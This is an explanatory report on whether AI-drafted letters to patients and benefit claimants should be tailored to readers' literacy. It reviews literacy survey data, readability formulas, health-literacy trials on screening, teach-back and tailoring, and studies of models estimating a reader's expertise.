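# Should AI systems fit their explanations to the literacy of the people they affect?

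## The people affected and the ways an explanation can be fitted to them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help write explanations for people who have never used them. Hospitals use them to draft letters and comments on test results, and public agencies use AI in handling claims. An *affected person* is someone whom an AI system's output concerns but who is not its user. Affected people differ in how well they read, how easily they handle numbers and how much they know about medicine or benefit rules. A model could estimate how much each person will understand and write a version to match, or everyone could receive the same plain text.

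Two invented cases show what depends on whether an explanation fits its reader. A 71-year-old man comes home from hospital with a discharge letter that a model drafted and his doctor signed. It lists a new medicine, a changed dose of an old one and the symptoms for which he should return. He now has to take the right pills. A 34-year-old woman receives a letter from a benefits office, also drafted by a model, saying that her housing benefit will stop. She has a few weeks to decide whether to contest the decision. Neither of them used the model that drafted their letter or could ask it questions.

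### Three routes to the reader

The man's letter reached him through a professional who passed on a draft. *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) describes a tool of this kind at Stanford Medicine, which drafts a plain-language explanation of a test result for a physician to review and approve before the patient gets it. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, reports that its staff have written over 55,000 messages to patients with a similar feature from Epic, a maker of medical-records software. Clinicians who started from the draft saved an average of nine seconds per comment, and patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about their results. The drop in messages doesn't show whether those patients understood more, whether clinicians used the draft for the simpler results, or whether a complete-looking message put people off asking.

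The time savings can be much larger for longer documents. Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70%* (2026) covers a small Cardiff trial of a tool that turns clinical conversations into draft notes; critical care clinicians there also spent 54% less time on discharge letters. All these figures measure the clinician's work, not whether a patient could follow the letter. Hospitals must also decide whether to tell patients when AI has drafted a message. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, UC San Diego Health tells them with the line "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name.

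The woman's letter came by a second route, straight from an institution, and perhaps nobody who knows her read it first. Institutions already use AI in decisions of this sort. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) criticizes an AI-driven program for prior authorization, the approval that an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) cites a member of Congress who says that some employees at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses AI in claims processing, report that the technology produces incorrect information. Both accounts concern the processing of claims. Writing the letter is a separate task, but similar software could easily do it, and a mistake made in processing would then reach the claimant in clear, confident prose.

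On the third route, people put the text they have received into an assistant of their own. *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* (Ruder, 2025) describes Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee whose doctor had written that her blood tests were fine overall. Miller asked about two abnormal values and, while she waited for the reply, gave the results to Claude, which she said gave her "a clear understanding of the abnormalities." Her feeling that she understood does not show that the explanation was right, but she had become a user and could ask again about anything she did not follow. An assistant cannot, however, restore a fact about the person's case that the sender left out. If a benefits letter lacks the appeal deadline, an assistant may know the general rule, but it cannot check which date applies.

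### What readers differ in

The definition of *literacy* used by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, covers finding, understanding and evaluating written texts to achieve one's goals. *Numeracy* is the ability to use and reason with mathematical information in adult life. The woman needs both skills to see that her recorded income is over the limit and to count thirty days from the date on the letter.

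*Health literacy* covers more than reading. *Health Literacy in Healthy People 2030*, the official account from ODPHP, the US health department's disease-prevention office, defines it as the ability to find, understand and use information and services for health decisions. The current US definition refers to "well-informed" decisions, where an older one referred to "appropriate" ones, and this change affects how far anyone may simplify. A letter that left out a treatment's risks might lead a patient to the decision his doctor thinks appropriate, but that decision would not be well informed. ODPHP also defines organizational health literacy as the degree to which an organization enables people to find, understand and use information, which makes a confusing letter the sender's failing as well as the reader's.

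*Subject knowledge* is what the reader already knows about the subject. A retired nurse may easily read a discharge letter but struggle with a notice about housing benefit. The Center for Health Care Strategies (CHCS) in the US notes that even strong readers may struggle with unfamiliar health terms. It also distinguishes health literacy from proficiency in English. An accountant who has just arrived from Poland may need the letter in Polish rather than in shorter English sentences.

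Survey data also show that adults can be weak in literacy but not numeracy, or the reverse. In 2023 the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* divides the adults with low skills into 64% who were weak in both literacy and numeracy, 20% who were weak in literacy only and 16% who were weak in numeracy only. In the United States and England, the numeracy-only group made up more than a fifth of adults with low skills. A single "level" would misdescribe people who are weak in only one skill. Someone who reads well but struggles with percentages needs the figures explained and gains little from simpler vocabulary.

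The same survey has the best current figures on how common limited literacy is. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* defines low skills as a score at or below Level 1, the second-lowest of six bands, in either literacy or numeracy. In 2023, 31% of adults in the participating OECD countries had low skills, including 37% in the United States and 24% in England. Roughly 26% of adults across the participating OECD countries had low literacy, and the rest of the 31% were weak only in numeracy. NCES's *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) reports that 28% of US adults were at Level 1 or below in literacy, up from 19% in 2017, and 34% were in numeracy, up from 29%.

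Adults at these levels typically struggle to find one plainly stated fact in a short text or to fill in a basic form. OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) adds that most of them can understand basic sentences but reading still takes them effort, so a long text is a burden even when every sentence is easy.

These figures come from samples of whole populations, which include people who never use a chatbot, but they probably still understate the problem among patients and claimants. The survey covers adults only up to age 65, which excludes the man with the discharge letter, and older adults generally have lower skills. The OECD also found that adults with low skills are less likely to report good health and more likely to be outside the labor market. The survey did not test health literacy.

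### The reading grade formula

Writers who want to know whether a text is plain enough usually compute a *reading grade level*, an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs. The most familiar version is the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

Grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word has a grade level of 7.8 + 20.06 − 15.59 = 12.27, about the last year of an American high school. With 10 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word, the grade level is 3.9 + 16.52 − 15.59 = 4.83, about the level of a child of nine or ten.

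The weights come from *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975), a study of 531 enlisted US Navy personnel. Each sailor took a standard reading test and then received nine passages, out of a set of 18 from Navy training manuals, with every fifth word left blank for them to fill in. A passage received a given grade if half of the sailors who read at that grade filled at least 35% of its blanks correctly. Regression, a statistical method for fitting an equation to data, then produced the weights that best predicted those grades from sentence length and word length. Most of the sailors were recent high-school graduates with less than six months in the Navy, so they were very different from a 71-year-old with a heart condition.

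Kincaid and colleagues wrote that such formulas are accurate only to within one grade, and they seem less accurate than that for single passages. A passage on rope construction tested at grade 16.1, but the new formula put it at 11.8. Another, on when to salute, tested at 5.8, but the formula put it at 9.3. Familiarity probably explains part of this, since the sailors found Navy material easier than the older formulas predicted, which Kincaid and colleagues attributed partly to their knowing its vocabulary. The formula doesn't account for what a reader knows, so it treats "stent" and "sepsis" as easy words and "television" as a hard one.

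The score is also easy to game. As Kincaid and colleagues remarked, a writer can cut sentences in two. In the worked example, going from 20 words per sentence to 10 lowers the score by 3.9 grades, even if every difficult word stays. Reversing the order of the words in each sentence would not change the score, and neither would changing "take two tablets" to "take ten tablets." The formula measures two surface features of a text, and neither shows whether the text is true or complete.

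### Wording and content

*Wording* is how a fact is put, and *content* is which facts, reasons, risks and options the reader gets at all. An invented benefit notice shows how far apart the two can be:

> We have reviewed your circumstances, and your housing assistance will end on March 1 because your recorded monthly income of $2,140 is above the $2,000 limit. If you disagree with this decision, you may appeal in writing within 30 days of the date of this letter.

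If each number counts as a single one-syllable word, this scores about grade 16.1. Here is a rewrite that changes only the wording:

> Your housing benefit will stop on March 1 because your monthly income is over the limit. Our records show an income of $2,140, and the limit is $2,000. You have the right to appeal this decision. We must receive your appeal in writing within 30 days of the date on this letter.

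It scores about 5.0. A second rewrite has the same first four sentences and a shorter last one:

> Your housing benefit will stop on March 1 because your monthly income is over the limit. Our records show an income of $2,140, and the limit is $2,000. If you disagree with this decision, you have the right to appeal. We must receive your appeal in writing.

The simplified letter leaves out the appeal deadline. Every sentence in it is true, and at grade 4.6 it is easier to read than the complete version, but a claimant who takes six weeks to collect her payslips will lose an appeal that she might have won. The deadline is a *core fact*, which every version of an explanation must contain. The other core facts in this notice are the reason, the two income figures, the date the benefit stops, and the right to appeal in writing. Which facts are core depends partly on the law. Losing a core fact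 in simplification is an *omission*, and a reader who has only the simplified letter cannot detect it.

Deleting a phrase is the most obvious way to lose content, but vaguer wording can lose it too. A rewrite that replaced "within 30 days" with "soon" would still mention time but would no longer give the deadline. Simplification can also add content, and often should. Half a sentence on what an appeal is would make the explanation longer but help a claimant who has never made one.

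### Four policies

To help readers understand, a hospital or benefits office can give everyone the same plain version, tailor the explanation to each reader's tested literacy, tailor it to their estimated literacy, or let readers choose a version. *Tailoring* means giving different readers different versions according to their level. Any of these four policies can keep the core facts fixed and vary only the wording, and any of them, done badly, can leave out a deadline. Trials are needed to show how they compare in practice.

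Giving everyone the same plain version is half of what health agencies call *universal precautions*. In its toolkit, AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, asks providers to simplify communication and confirm understanding with every patient, without first sorting patients by ability. Providers often confirm understanding through *teach-back*, in which patients repeat the instructions in their own words and the clinician explains again whatever they got wrong. A nurse can do this at the bedside, but a benefits office that mails a plainly worded letter and hears nothing more has not checked whether the recipient understood it.

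Tailoring explanations by testing literacy requires a score for each reader. CHCS lists several tests, including the REALM-R, which measures whether people can read common medical words, and the Newest Vital Sign, a three-minute set of questions about the label on a pint of ice cream. It says testing should ideally take place outside the clinic, by appointment and with full consent, and that patients should be paid for their time. Many adults who struggle with reading hide it out of shame, and a surprise test may drive them away. A benefits office seems unlikely to meet these conditions for every claimant before it sends a letter.

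Tailoring by estimate means guessing a reader's literacy instead of testing it. Health staff have long done this informally, from signs such as missed appointments, half-completed forms, or a patient who says she has forgotten her reading glasses. A model would use *literacy signals*, meaning anything from which it might infer a reader's level, such as phrasing, spelling, typing behavior or data in a record. Tailoring each letter this way costs almost nothing, and the reader need not know it happened. But the signs can mislead, because people also miss appointments when they work shifts, and some patients really have forgotten their glasses. The available signals also differ across the three routes. A personal assistant can use its user's own sentences, whereas a system that drafts a decision letter may have little more than an application form, which a relative or an adviser may have filled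 in.

Letting readers choose their own form of explanation avoids having to guess or classify how well they read. CHCS suggests asking patients whether they prefer written materials, a conversation, a video or something else. An office could ask the same on its application form, or print a short and a full version on two sides of one sheet. A strong reader who is ill and tired could then read the short side. However, a claimant who picks the short version cannot know what the full one contains, so her choice is safe only if both versions state the deadline.

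## What health-literacy trials found about tailoring and about one plain version for all

Health researchers compared these policies long before language models could draft a letter. Most of their evidence comes from clinic patients and volunteers in online surveys, and none of the trials below involved benefit claimants.

### Why US agencies advise against testing every patient

The name *universal precautions* comes from infection control, where staff handle every patient's blood as if it were infectious. Under the health-literacy version, described in *Health Literacy Universal Precautions Are Still a Distant Dream* (2017), providers make all health information easier to understand, confirm that everyone has understood it, and simplify tasks such as filling in forms.

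In *How to Bridge the Health Literacy Gap*, a guide for family doctors, Weiss (2014) reports that AHRQ and the American Medical Association recommend against routine literacy testing because no evidence shows that it improves patients' outcomes. Limited health literacy is also so common that sorting patients by literacy gains little. In a 2003 national survey, about a third of US adults had limited health literacy, as did 59% of those aged 65 and over. Strong readers can have it too. Weiss describes a university professor whose doctor told him to eat less sodium, and who admitted a month later that he did not know what sodium was.

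Weiss led the team that developed the Newest Vital Sign, the test built around an ice-cream label. But in *Assessing Patients' Health Literacy Skills Not Necessary in Clinical Practice*, Weiss (2018) argued that clinics should not use it or any similar test to label patients in routine care. Outside research, he allowed testing only when doctors doubt that limited literacy is common in their practice, in which case they can test their next 100 patients to find out.

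Few clinics follow the whole policy. In 2014, 70% of US adults said their providers always gave them easy-to-understand instructions, but only 29% said providers used teach-back with them, and 17% said providers offered help with forms. Older, less educated and minority patients were more likely to report this kind of care. Providers may therefore have been guessing who needed it, which universal precautions should make unnecessary.

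Hadden and Kripalani (2019), in *Health Literacy 2.0*, treat the shortfall as a reason to bring screening back. They propose plain language for all patients and extra help for those whose answers to a few short questions suggest difficulty, because staff do not have time for teach-back and medication support with everyone. Two US health systems had already recorded such answers for more than 615,000 patients, usually in under a minute each. Under this proposal, the score mainly determines who gets staff time. Software can draft plain letters for every patient with little effort, but nurses' time remains scarce, so a hospital could have good reason to find out who needs a phone call even if it sends everyone the same letter.

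### How well clinicians judge literacy

Without a test, clinicians often misjudge which patients have trouble with health information. *The Agreement between Patients' and Healthcare Professionals' Assessment of Patients' Health Literacy* (Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020) reviewed seven studies in which clinicians rated patients' health literacy and the patients took a test or filled in a questionnaire. In six of them, clinicians rated 22% to 58% of patients too high and 5% to 29% too low. These ranges are rough because some studies counted errors among all patients and others only among patients with limited literacy. In one study, a short reading test flagged 41% of patients, while doctors thought that 90% had no problem.

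Several of the studies measured agreement with *kappa*, a statistic that equals 0 when two ratings agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Three of them found values of 0.03, 0.09 and 0.19. The highest value was 0.43, from a study in which doctors estimated their patients' reading level.

Clinicians sometimes underestimate patients' health literacy. *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy* found that family doctors rated patients below the patients' own self-assessment in 39.0% of cases and above it in 22.9%. The doctors' ratings fell furthest below the patients' own when the patient was older, male or had several chronic diseases. Some of those patients may have overrated themselves. But the 71-year-old with the discharge letter is the kind of patient these doctors tended to rate lower than the patients rated themselves, and he might get less information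 than he could use.

Patients who hide reading problems also make their literacy harder to judge. In interviews for *How the stigma of low literacy can impair patient-professional spoken interactions*, every participant described hiding a reading problem from health staff at some point. They claimed to have left their glasses at home, promised to read something later, or brought along someone they trusted. When one woman could not complete a form, she said she felt unwell, grabbed the form and ran out. Most of the doctors interviewed for *Greek medical professionals approaches and understanding of health literacy* admitted that they might have misjudged a patient's literacy, commonly by overestimating it, and mainly early in the relationship. An AI system drafting a single letter to a stranger is also at that early stage, unless the patient's record contains more information about them.

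### Whether screening shames patients

People hide reading problems largely out of shame. For *Shame and health literacy* (1996), researchers interviewed 202 patients at a public hospital in Atlanta, most of them poor and African American. About 43% had inadequate or marginal health literacy, and two-thirds of that group admitted they had trouble reading. Of the 58 people who admitted it, about 40% said they felt ashamed, 67% had never told their spouse, and 19% had never told anyone.

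Wolf, Williams and colleagues (2007) interviewed 283 patients at an urban public hospital for *Patients' shame and attitudes toward discussing the results of literacy screening*. Almost half of those who read at or below third-grade level said they were ashamed of their reading difficulties, compared with 19% at fourth- to sixth-grade level and 6.5% at seventh- to eighth-grade level. Yet more than 90% of patients with low or marginal literacy thought it would help if the doctor or nurse knew they did not understand some medical words.

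Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about literacy tests from patients' shame at reading badly, and that shame alone does not prove that a test does harm. *The health care experience of patients with low literacy* argues that shame is a reason to screen, because patients who will not disclose a problem may need a test before anyone can help them. *Shame, health literacy and consent* warns that such patients may evade the test or avoid health services altogether.

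Hadden and Kripalani argue that the embarrassment arose with tools that resemble a school test, and that patients do not object to a few respectful questions. Even a real test may not embarrass people much. In 2008, a group of US primary care clinics gave patients the Newest Vital Sign at intake. Of the 179 who also completed a survey after their visit, more than 99% said the test had not made them feel ashamed, and 97% said they would recommend screening. Those figures leave out patients who declined the test or the survey, who may well be the most ashamed. Still, the evidence that screening shames patients is weaker than the evidence that clinicians misjudge them.

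### A trial that told doctors about their patients' literacy

A better reason not to screen is that no benefit has been proven. Hadden and Kripalani discuss a randomized trial at a US public hospital that tested the most direct way screening could help, by informing the doctor. Researchers screened patients with diabetes, enrolled 182 with limited health literacy, and randomly chose which of 63 primary care physicians to tell about their patients' limited literacy.

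The notified physicians had 3.2 times the odds of using the strategies that experts recommend for such patients. They were also less satisfied with their visits (81% against 93%), and fewer of them felt effective (38% against 53%), although chance could explain the second gap. Their patients' confidence in managing their own condition, or *self-efficacy*, averaged 12.6 points, against 12.9 among the other physicians' patients, so the extra strategies made no visible difference. Even so, 96% of patients and 64% of the notified physicians found the screening useful.

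Patients can reasonably want their doctors to know about a difficulty even if telling them brings no measurable benefit. The physicians in the trial were told about the problem but not trained to deal with it, which may be why they felt worse about their visits. A language model can use the same information immediately by rewriting the text, so the trial does not rule out a benefit from tailored letters. But it does suggest that accurate information about a reader is of little use without an effective way to respond to it. The trial can't show whether screening upsets patients, because both groups were screened.

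### Two trials of matching the tool to the reader

Testing tailoring directly requires giving different versions to people at every literacy level and comparing how well each group does with each version. Ayre, Bonner and colleagues (2019) did this in *Randomized trial of planning tools to reduce unhealthy snacking*, with 440 Australian adults from a market research panel. They measured health literacy with the Newest Vital Sign, scored from 0 to 6, and randomly assigned each person one of three online aids.

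The *guided plan* used simple words and pictures. Participants picked a difficult moment from a list, such as being bored, and matched it with a response from another list, such as eating a piece of fruit. For the *standard plan*, participants were asked to write their own plan in as much detail as possible. The third group read a fact sheet about healthy snacks.

Four weeks later, 373 people reported what they had been eating. The three groups did not differ overall, but people with low literacy scores had eaten less with the guided plan, and people with high scores had eaten less with the standard one. Statisticians call this an *interaction* because the effect of the plan depended on the reader's literacy. Without a reversal like this, one version is best for everyone and tailoring has no benefit.

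Ayre, Cvejic and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of health literacy, screening, and participant choice on action plans*, repeated the comparison with 1,769 people, nearly all of them overweight or with type 2 diabetes. They randomly divided participants into three groups. The first group received plans at random, the second received plans based on a literacy test, and the third chose their own. The first group provides the cleanest comparison of the two plans. The table gives the estimated difference in weekly servings of unhealthy snacks.

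| Trial | Score two points below average | Score two points above average | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayre and colleagues, 2019 | 7.7 fewer with the guided plan | 6.2 fewer with the standard plan | p = 0.03 |
| Ayre and colleagues, 2020 | 10.0 fewer with the guided plan | 3.0 fewer with the standard plan | p = 0.054 |

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The 2020 interaction is slightly above that threshold but in the same direction as the 2019 result, and it would be a mistake to treat the 2019 value of 0.03 as proof and the 2020 value of 0.054 as refutation.

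The 2020 estimate has other weaknesses. A third of the group did not complete the follow-up, which left 398 people, and the estimate relies on what they remembered eating over a month. A few reports were extreme, with changes of up to 430 servings a week. When Ayre and colleagues removed eight influential reports, the p-value fell to 0.025, but the interaction shrank by about a third.

The evidence that the guided plan helps weaker readers is better than the evidence that it hurts stronger ones. In 2020 the standard plan's advantage among strong readers could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.529). The score above which the standard plan became the better choice also rose, from about 3.6 in 2019, which was close to the average, to about 5 out of a possible 6 in 2020.

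Snacking did not differ significantly by whether a test, the participant or chance selected the plan. People with a plan matched to their test score cut 1.79 more servings a week than people who chose their own (p = 0.067), but this gap fell to 0.45 once the researchers removed 24 influential reports. People who could choose did not sort themselves by literacy. About two-thirds took the guided plan, and their average literacy score was almost the same as that of the people who took the standard one. The researchers had labeled one plan "basic" and the other "advanced," which may have influenced the choice.

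The 2020 trial had no group in which everyone received the guided plan, as universal precautions would recommend. But about half of the people in the chance group got that plan, and those people cut their snacks by an average of 2.5 servings a week, compared with 3.0 among people allocated by test. Ayre and colleagues did not compare these raw averages, and individuals varied so much that the half-serving difference could easily be due to chance. Still, this is the closest either trial comes to comparing testing everyone with giving everyone the simple version. Ayre and colleagues concluded that making the guided plan the default may be more practical than tailoring.

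### Why a planning tool differs from a letter

Both trials tested tools that help people act, and the 2019 trial suggests why strong readers might do worse with a simple one. In the standard plan, participants did the writing themselves. A third of the people with the lowest scores wrote no plan, compared with 13% of those with adequate literacy. Strong readers wrote longer plans and often used ideas that were not in the guided lists, such as preparing healthy snacks in advance. The guided plan did not leave them free to do this.

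When people only have to understand a text, they don't need to make this kind of contribution, so simplifying the wording takes nothing comparable away. A strong reader can still learn an appeal deadline from a short sentence. According to Ayre and colleagues, several earlier reviews had found that simpler health information helps people with low literacy understand it without making things worse for others. They also cite goal-setting theories, which hold that mental effort can make people more engaged with a plan if it isn't too hard. The effort of decoding a sentence about tablets seems unlikely to have the same effect.

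Besides being worded differently, the guided plan required everyone to finish a plan, while the standard version accepted whatever people typed. That requirement may explain some of the benefit to weaker readers. The fact sheet was the only aid that people merely had to understand, and it came in a single version. So neither trial compared a simple text with a complex one.

A benefits letter can state the reason for the decision, the income figures and the deadline equally plainly for everyone. Claimants may want different help with gathering evidence and writing an appeal. One may want a checklist of documents and another a blank page. An office could enclose both without estimating anyone's literacy, because a claimant who gets a checklist can still write her own letter.

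### What the reviews of tailoring add

Schapira, Swartz and colleagues (2017), in *Tailoring educational and behavioral interventions to level of health literacy*, looked for every study that compared tailored help with help that was the same for everyone. Nine of the 2,323 records qualified. Five had positive results, three had negative results and one had mixed results. The positive results were for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and the negative results were for heart disease, glaucoma and nutrition.

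A count of five against three doesn't measure how large the benefits were. The studies also tested very different interventions, from literacy lessons to telling physicians about a patient's limited literacy. Educational materials, the category closest to a letter, appear among both the successes and the failures. Materials that weren't tailored also weren't necessarily plain. If a tailored leaflet did better than an ordinary one full of jargon, a plain leaflet for everyone might have done just as well.

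Hovingh, Elderson-van Duin and colleagues (2025), in *Tailoring for Health Literacy in the Design and Development of eHealth Interventions*, reviewed 31 randomized trials of tailored apps, websites and similar tools. They planned to assess whether the tools worked but dropped that aim because the trials differed too much in design, participants and the amount of help they gave. Most of the tools matched their content to the user's knowledge, beliefs or motivation; a program for smokers, for example, might address the smoker's own reasons for quitting. The review excluded studies that dealt only with wording and readability, and few of the 31 trials mentioned health literacy as a basis for the design. It therefore provides almost no evidence on whether a weaker reader needs a differently worded letter.

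Hospitals continue to try tailoring. *Health Literacy Initiative Improves Discharge Education*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, describes a children's heart unit in California that screened 150 caregivers during 2023. Nurses gave each caregiver materials at one of several levels and then used teach-back. Loma Linda University, which runs the hospital, reports that readmissions within 30 days of discharge after surgical repair fell from 12.3% in 2022 to 10.5% in 2023. The project had no comparison group, so the fall could have other causes. Even if the project caused it, the reason may have been the teach-back rather than the tailored materials.

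### The evidence for checking understanding

Teach-back also fits an explanation to the person, but it does so in response to a mistake the person has made, so nobody has to predict who will go wrong. For example, a retired nurse who misreads a dose gets a second explanation, while a weak reader who repeats the instructions correctly does not need one.

Many studies have tested teach-back, mostly with favorable results. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, found the method effective in 95% of the studies it covered, but most of those studies measured learning right after the session, when people had had little time to forget.

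Stricter reviews are more cautious. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, found nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants. They had moderate confidence that programs with teach-back help caregivers give medicines accurately and safely, and low confidence that the programs improve caregivers' knowledge of medicines. They rated none of the main outcomes at low risk of bias. The programs often also included pictures, demonstrations or a standard dosing syringe, so the trials cannot show how much of the benefit comes from teach-back.

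In *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, nurses on a telephone health helpline also used teach-back with callers. It had no overall effect on secondary outcomes such as callers' confidence. Among callers with inadequate health literacy, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 2.44 times as high with teach-back, compared with 1.19 times as high among other callers. The first estimate could plausibly be anything from no effect to a sixfold increase, so it is only a hint that checking understanding helps most where understanding is weakest.

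*Closing the loop* (2003) reports on recorded visits between 38 physicians and 74 diabetic patients with low health literacy. Physicians checked whether the patient had understood a new concept in only 12 of 61 visits. Patients whose physicians did so had about 15 times the odds of good blood-sugar control, with a plausible range from 2 to 111. This is the most striking number in this literature but the least trustworthy, because the range is so wide and physicians who check may also be better in other ways. Weiss tells family doctors that such patients are "15 times more likely" to have good control, which confuses odds with probabilities.

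The evidence on hospital readmissions has a similar weakness. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* describes a heart failure program in which 30-day readmissions fell from 27.0% to 10.2%, but teach-back was only one part of the program. Another study in the same review found no significant link between correct teach-back answers in hospital and later readmission.

### What a sender can take from these trials

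The trials support starting with one plain version of a written explanation. They give no good reason to test each reader's literacy first, and little evidence that strong readers need harder wording. They do not show that tailored letters fail, because few researchers have compared a tailored letter with a plain one. The Ayre trials matched people by a measured literacy score. A model that guesses the score will make more mistakes, so any benefit from matching would probably be smaller.

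Some advice for doctors talking with patients does not suit letters. Weiss recommends that doctors concentrate on two or three key messages, since patients can ask if they want more. The woman whose housing benefit is ending can't ask questions as she reads her letter, and its core facts alone come to more than three messages. A benefits office that adopts plain wording should not also limit its letters to two or three messages.

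The office also needs a substitute for teach-back. It could phone claimants a week after the letter and ask them to say what they must do and by when. If it has too few staff to phone everyone, it could start with claimants who ask for help or who have not replied as the deadline approaches. Choosing them this way doesn't require estimating anyone's literacy.

A trial for her situation would be simple to design. An agency could randomly send claimants either a standard plain letter or one matched to their literacy, with the same core facts in both. It could then ask the claimants to state the deadline, and it could count how many of those who wanted to appeal did so in time.

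## How a model estimates a reader's level and writes to it

To tailor text by estimate, a system collects literacy signals, uses them to estimate the reader's level, chooses a version to suit that level and writes the text. With a language model, choosing the version can take a single line in the prompt. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models as discharge educators on simulated patients, the prompt includes each patient's age, sex, race, education and health literacy, along with an instruction to adapt language and pace to the patient. An error at any step reaches the reader, so the text will fit badly if the estimate is wrong or the model can't write at the chosen level.

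Most experiments on these steps involve users, who provide the signals themselves by typing.

### Estimating from what a user types

Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, describe a system that estimates how much a user knows about the subject of each question from its wording and the way the user typed it. Software logs when the user presses and releases each key, then summarizes the typing of each word in 12 numbers, such as how long the user held the keys, how long they paused between them and how often they pressed backspace. A language model receives the question, these numbers and ten earlier questions from the same user, each labeled with the user's rating of their own expertise. It picks one of five levels, from novice to expert. A second prompt then sets the detail and terminology of the answer to match.

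Keystroke data can help a model estimate a user's expertise when the wording of a request is misleading. One self-described expert in computer science typed "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling." From the text alone, the model classed the user as a novice who wanted an overview. When it also had data showing that the user had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, it classed the user as an expert.

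Park and colleagues collected 1,270 questions on chemistry, computer science and business from 40 participants, mostly university students. On the five-point scale, the system's estimates differed from the participants' own ratings by 0.398 points on average, compared with 1.162 for the best earlier method. Little of that improvement came from keystrokes, since the text alone gave an error of 0.488. The earlier methods were also easy to beat. About half the questions came from people who rated themselves novices on the topic, so a program that always answered "novice" would have beaten those methods, with an average error of about 0.95. Much of the system's accuracy seems to come from the ten labeled examples, because it did worse when the examples came from other people.

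Participants rated answers fitted to their stated level 4.36 out of 5 on average, and ordinary answers 3.71. Sixteen of them later returned to rate new answers to their old questions. They rated answers fitted to their stated level 4.01, answers fitted to the estimated level 3.98 and ordinary answers 3.59. These users therefore liked answers fitted to the estimated level about as much as answers fitted to the level they had stated. Their ratings don't show whether they understood more.

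### Fitted answers in a timed exam

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured performance as well as opinion. In *passive personalization*, the system adapts its answers without giving the user control over them. The study's assistant answered questions about a business software platform. It gave novices detailed, step-by-step explanations with little jargon and experts short technical answers.

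Sixteen users of the platform answered two sets of eight certification questions, with ten minutes for each set. They had the fitted assistant for one set and the ordinary assistant for the other. Three experts never consulted the assistant, which left 13 people. On the questions where they used the assistant, they averaged 62.0% with the fitted version and 58.1% with the ordinary one. Novices and experts scored higher with the fitted version, while intermediate users scored five points lower. With so few people, chance could easily explain all of these differences.

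The participants also reported a higher mental load with the fitted assistant and found its answers slightly harder to understand. Li and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations for novices were a burden under time pressure. When four of the novices later compared answers without a time limit, they preferred the fitted ones about 80% of the time. Which answers suited them therefore depended on their circumstances as well as their level. A claimant who opens her letter three days before the appeal deadline may want less explanation than she would have a month earlier.

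Li and colleagues set each person's level in advance, based on their job and experience. If the assistant had estimated it from the questions, it would probably have mistaken novices for experts. Novices often copied the exam questions almost word for word, although the instructions told them not to. Their queries were nearly twice as long as the experts' and contained more jargon, and a language model that judged expertise from the wording rated the novices higher. A claimant's own assistant could make the same mistake when she pastes in a decision letter, because the letter uses the benefits office's vocabulary.

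### Estimating without a word from the reader

The man who came home from hospital never typed anything to the model that drafted his discharge letter, so it had no phrasing, keystrokes or labeled examples from him to work with. It could estimate his literacy only from his records or a professional's opinion of him.

Campbell, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Can patients with low health literacy be identified from routine primary care*, tried to predict which of 1,501 people who had seen a UK family doctor about pain had low health literacy. Patients met that definition if they needed help reading medical instructions at least sometimes, and 16.1% did. The final model used only records: the number of prescriptions, other illnesses, mental health consultations and local deprivation. Deprivation was scored by practice, so all patients at a practice had the same score.

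Of every 100 patients in this sample, 16 had low health literacy. The model also flagged 16, but only about 6 of those had low health literacy, so it missed about 10 patients who did.

In *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms for Identifying Patients With Limited Health Literacy*, Koole, Shen and colleagues (2024) got better results with 753 new patients at a US spine clinic, 34.4% of whom had limited literacy on the Newest Vital Sign. Their model used age, two measures of neighborhood disadvantage, insurance, body mass index, race, college education and employment. It had a *c-statistic* of 0.766, which means that, given one patient with limited literacy and one without, it assigns the first a higher risk about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Campbell and colleagues' model had a c-statistic of 0.64.

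A signal that works in one clinic may fail in another. At the spine clinic, patients with limited literacy had a median age of 65, against 53 for the others. In the British sample, age had no significant link with literacy. Knowing that the man is 71 would therefore help a model estimate his literacy at the spine clinic, but would be almost no help in the British sample. Koole and colleagues describe their algorithm as far from ready for clinical use, and say that for now, gathering the information it needs would take longer than giving the patient the test.

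A system could also read what professionals have written about a patient. Bittner, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset and Resources for Identifying Patient Health Literacy Information*, had people label 589 hospital notes as showing low, normal or high health literacy, or nothing about it. Pairs of annotators often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.52 out of 1, or 0.63 when "normal" and "high" counted as the same label. On those merged labels, the best of four open language models also scored 0.63. The models had no special training for the task, so others may do better, but disputed labels make it hard to train or test a model. The models were also instructed to ignore evidence about whether a patient could read and write, which was treated as separate from health literacy, so a "low" label doesn't show whether the patient can read a letter.

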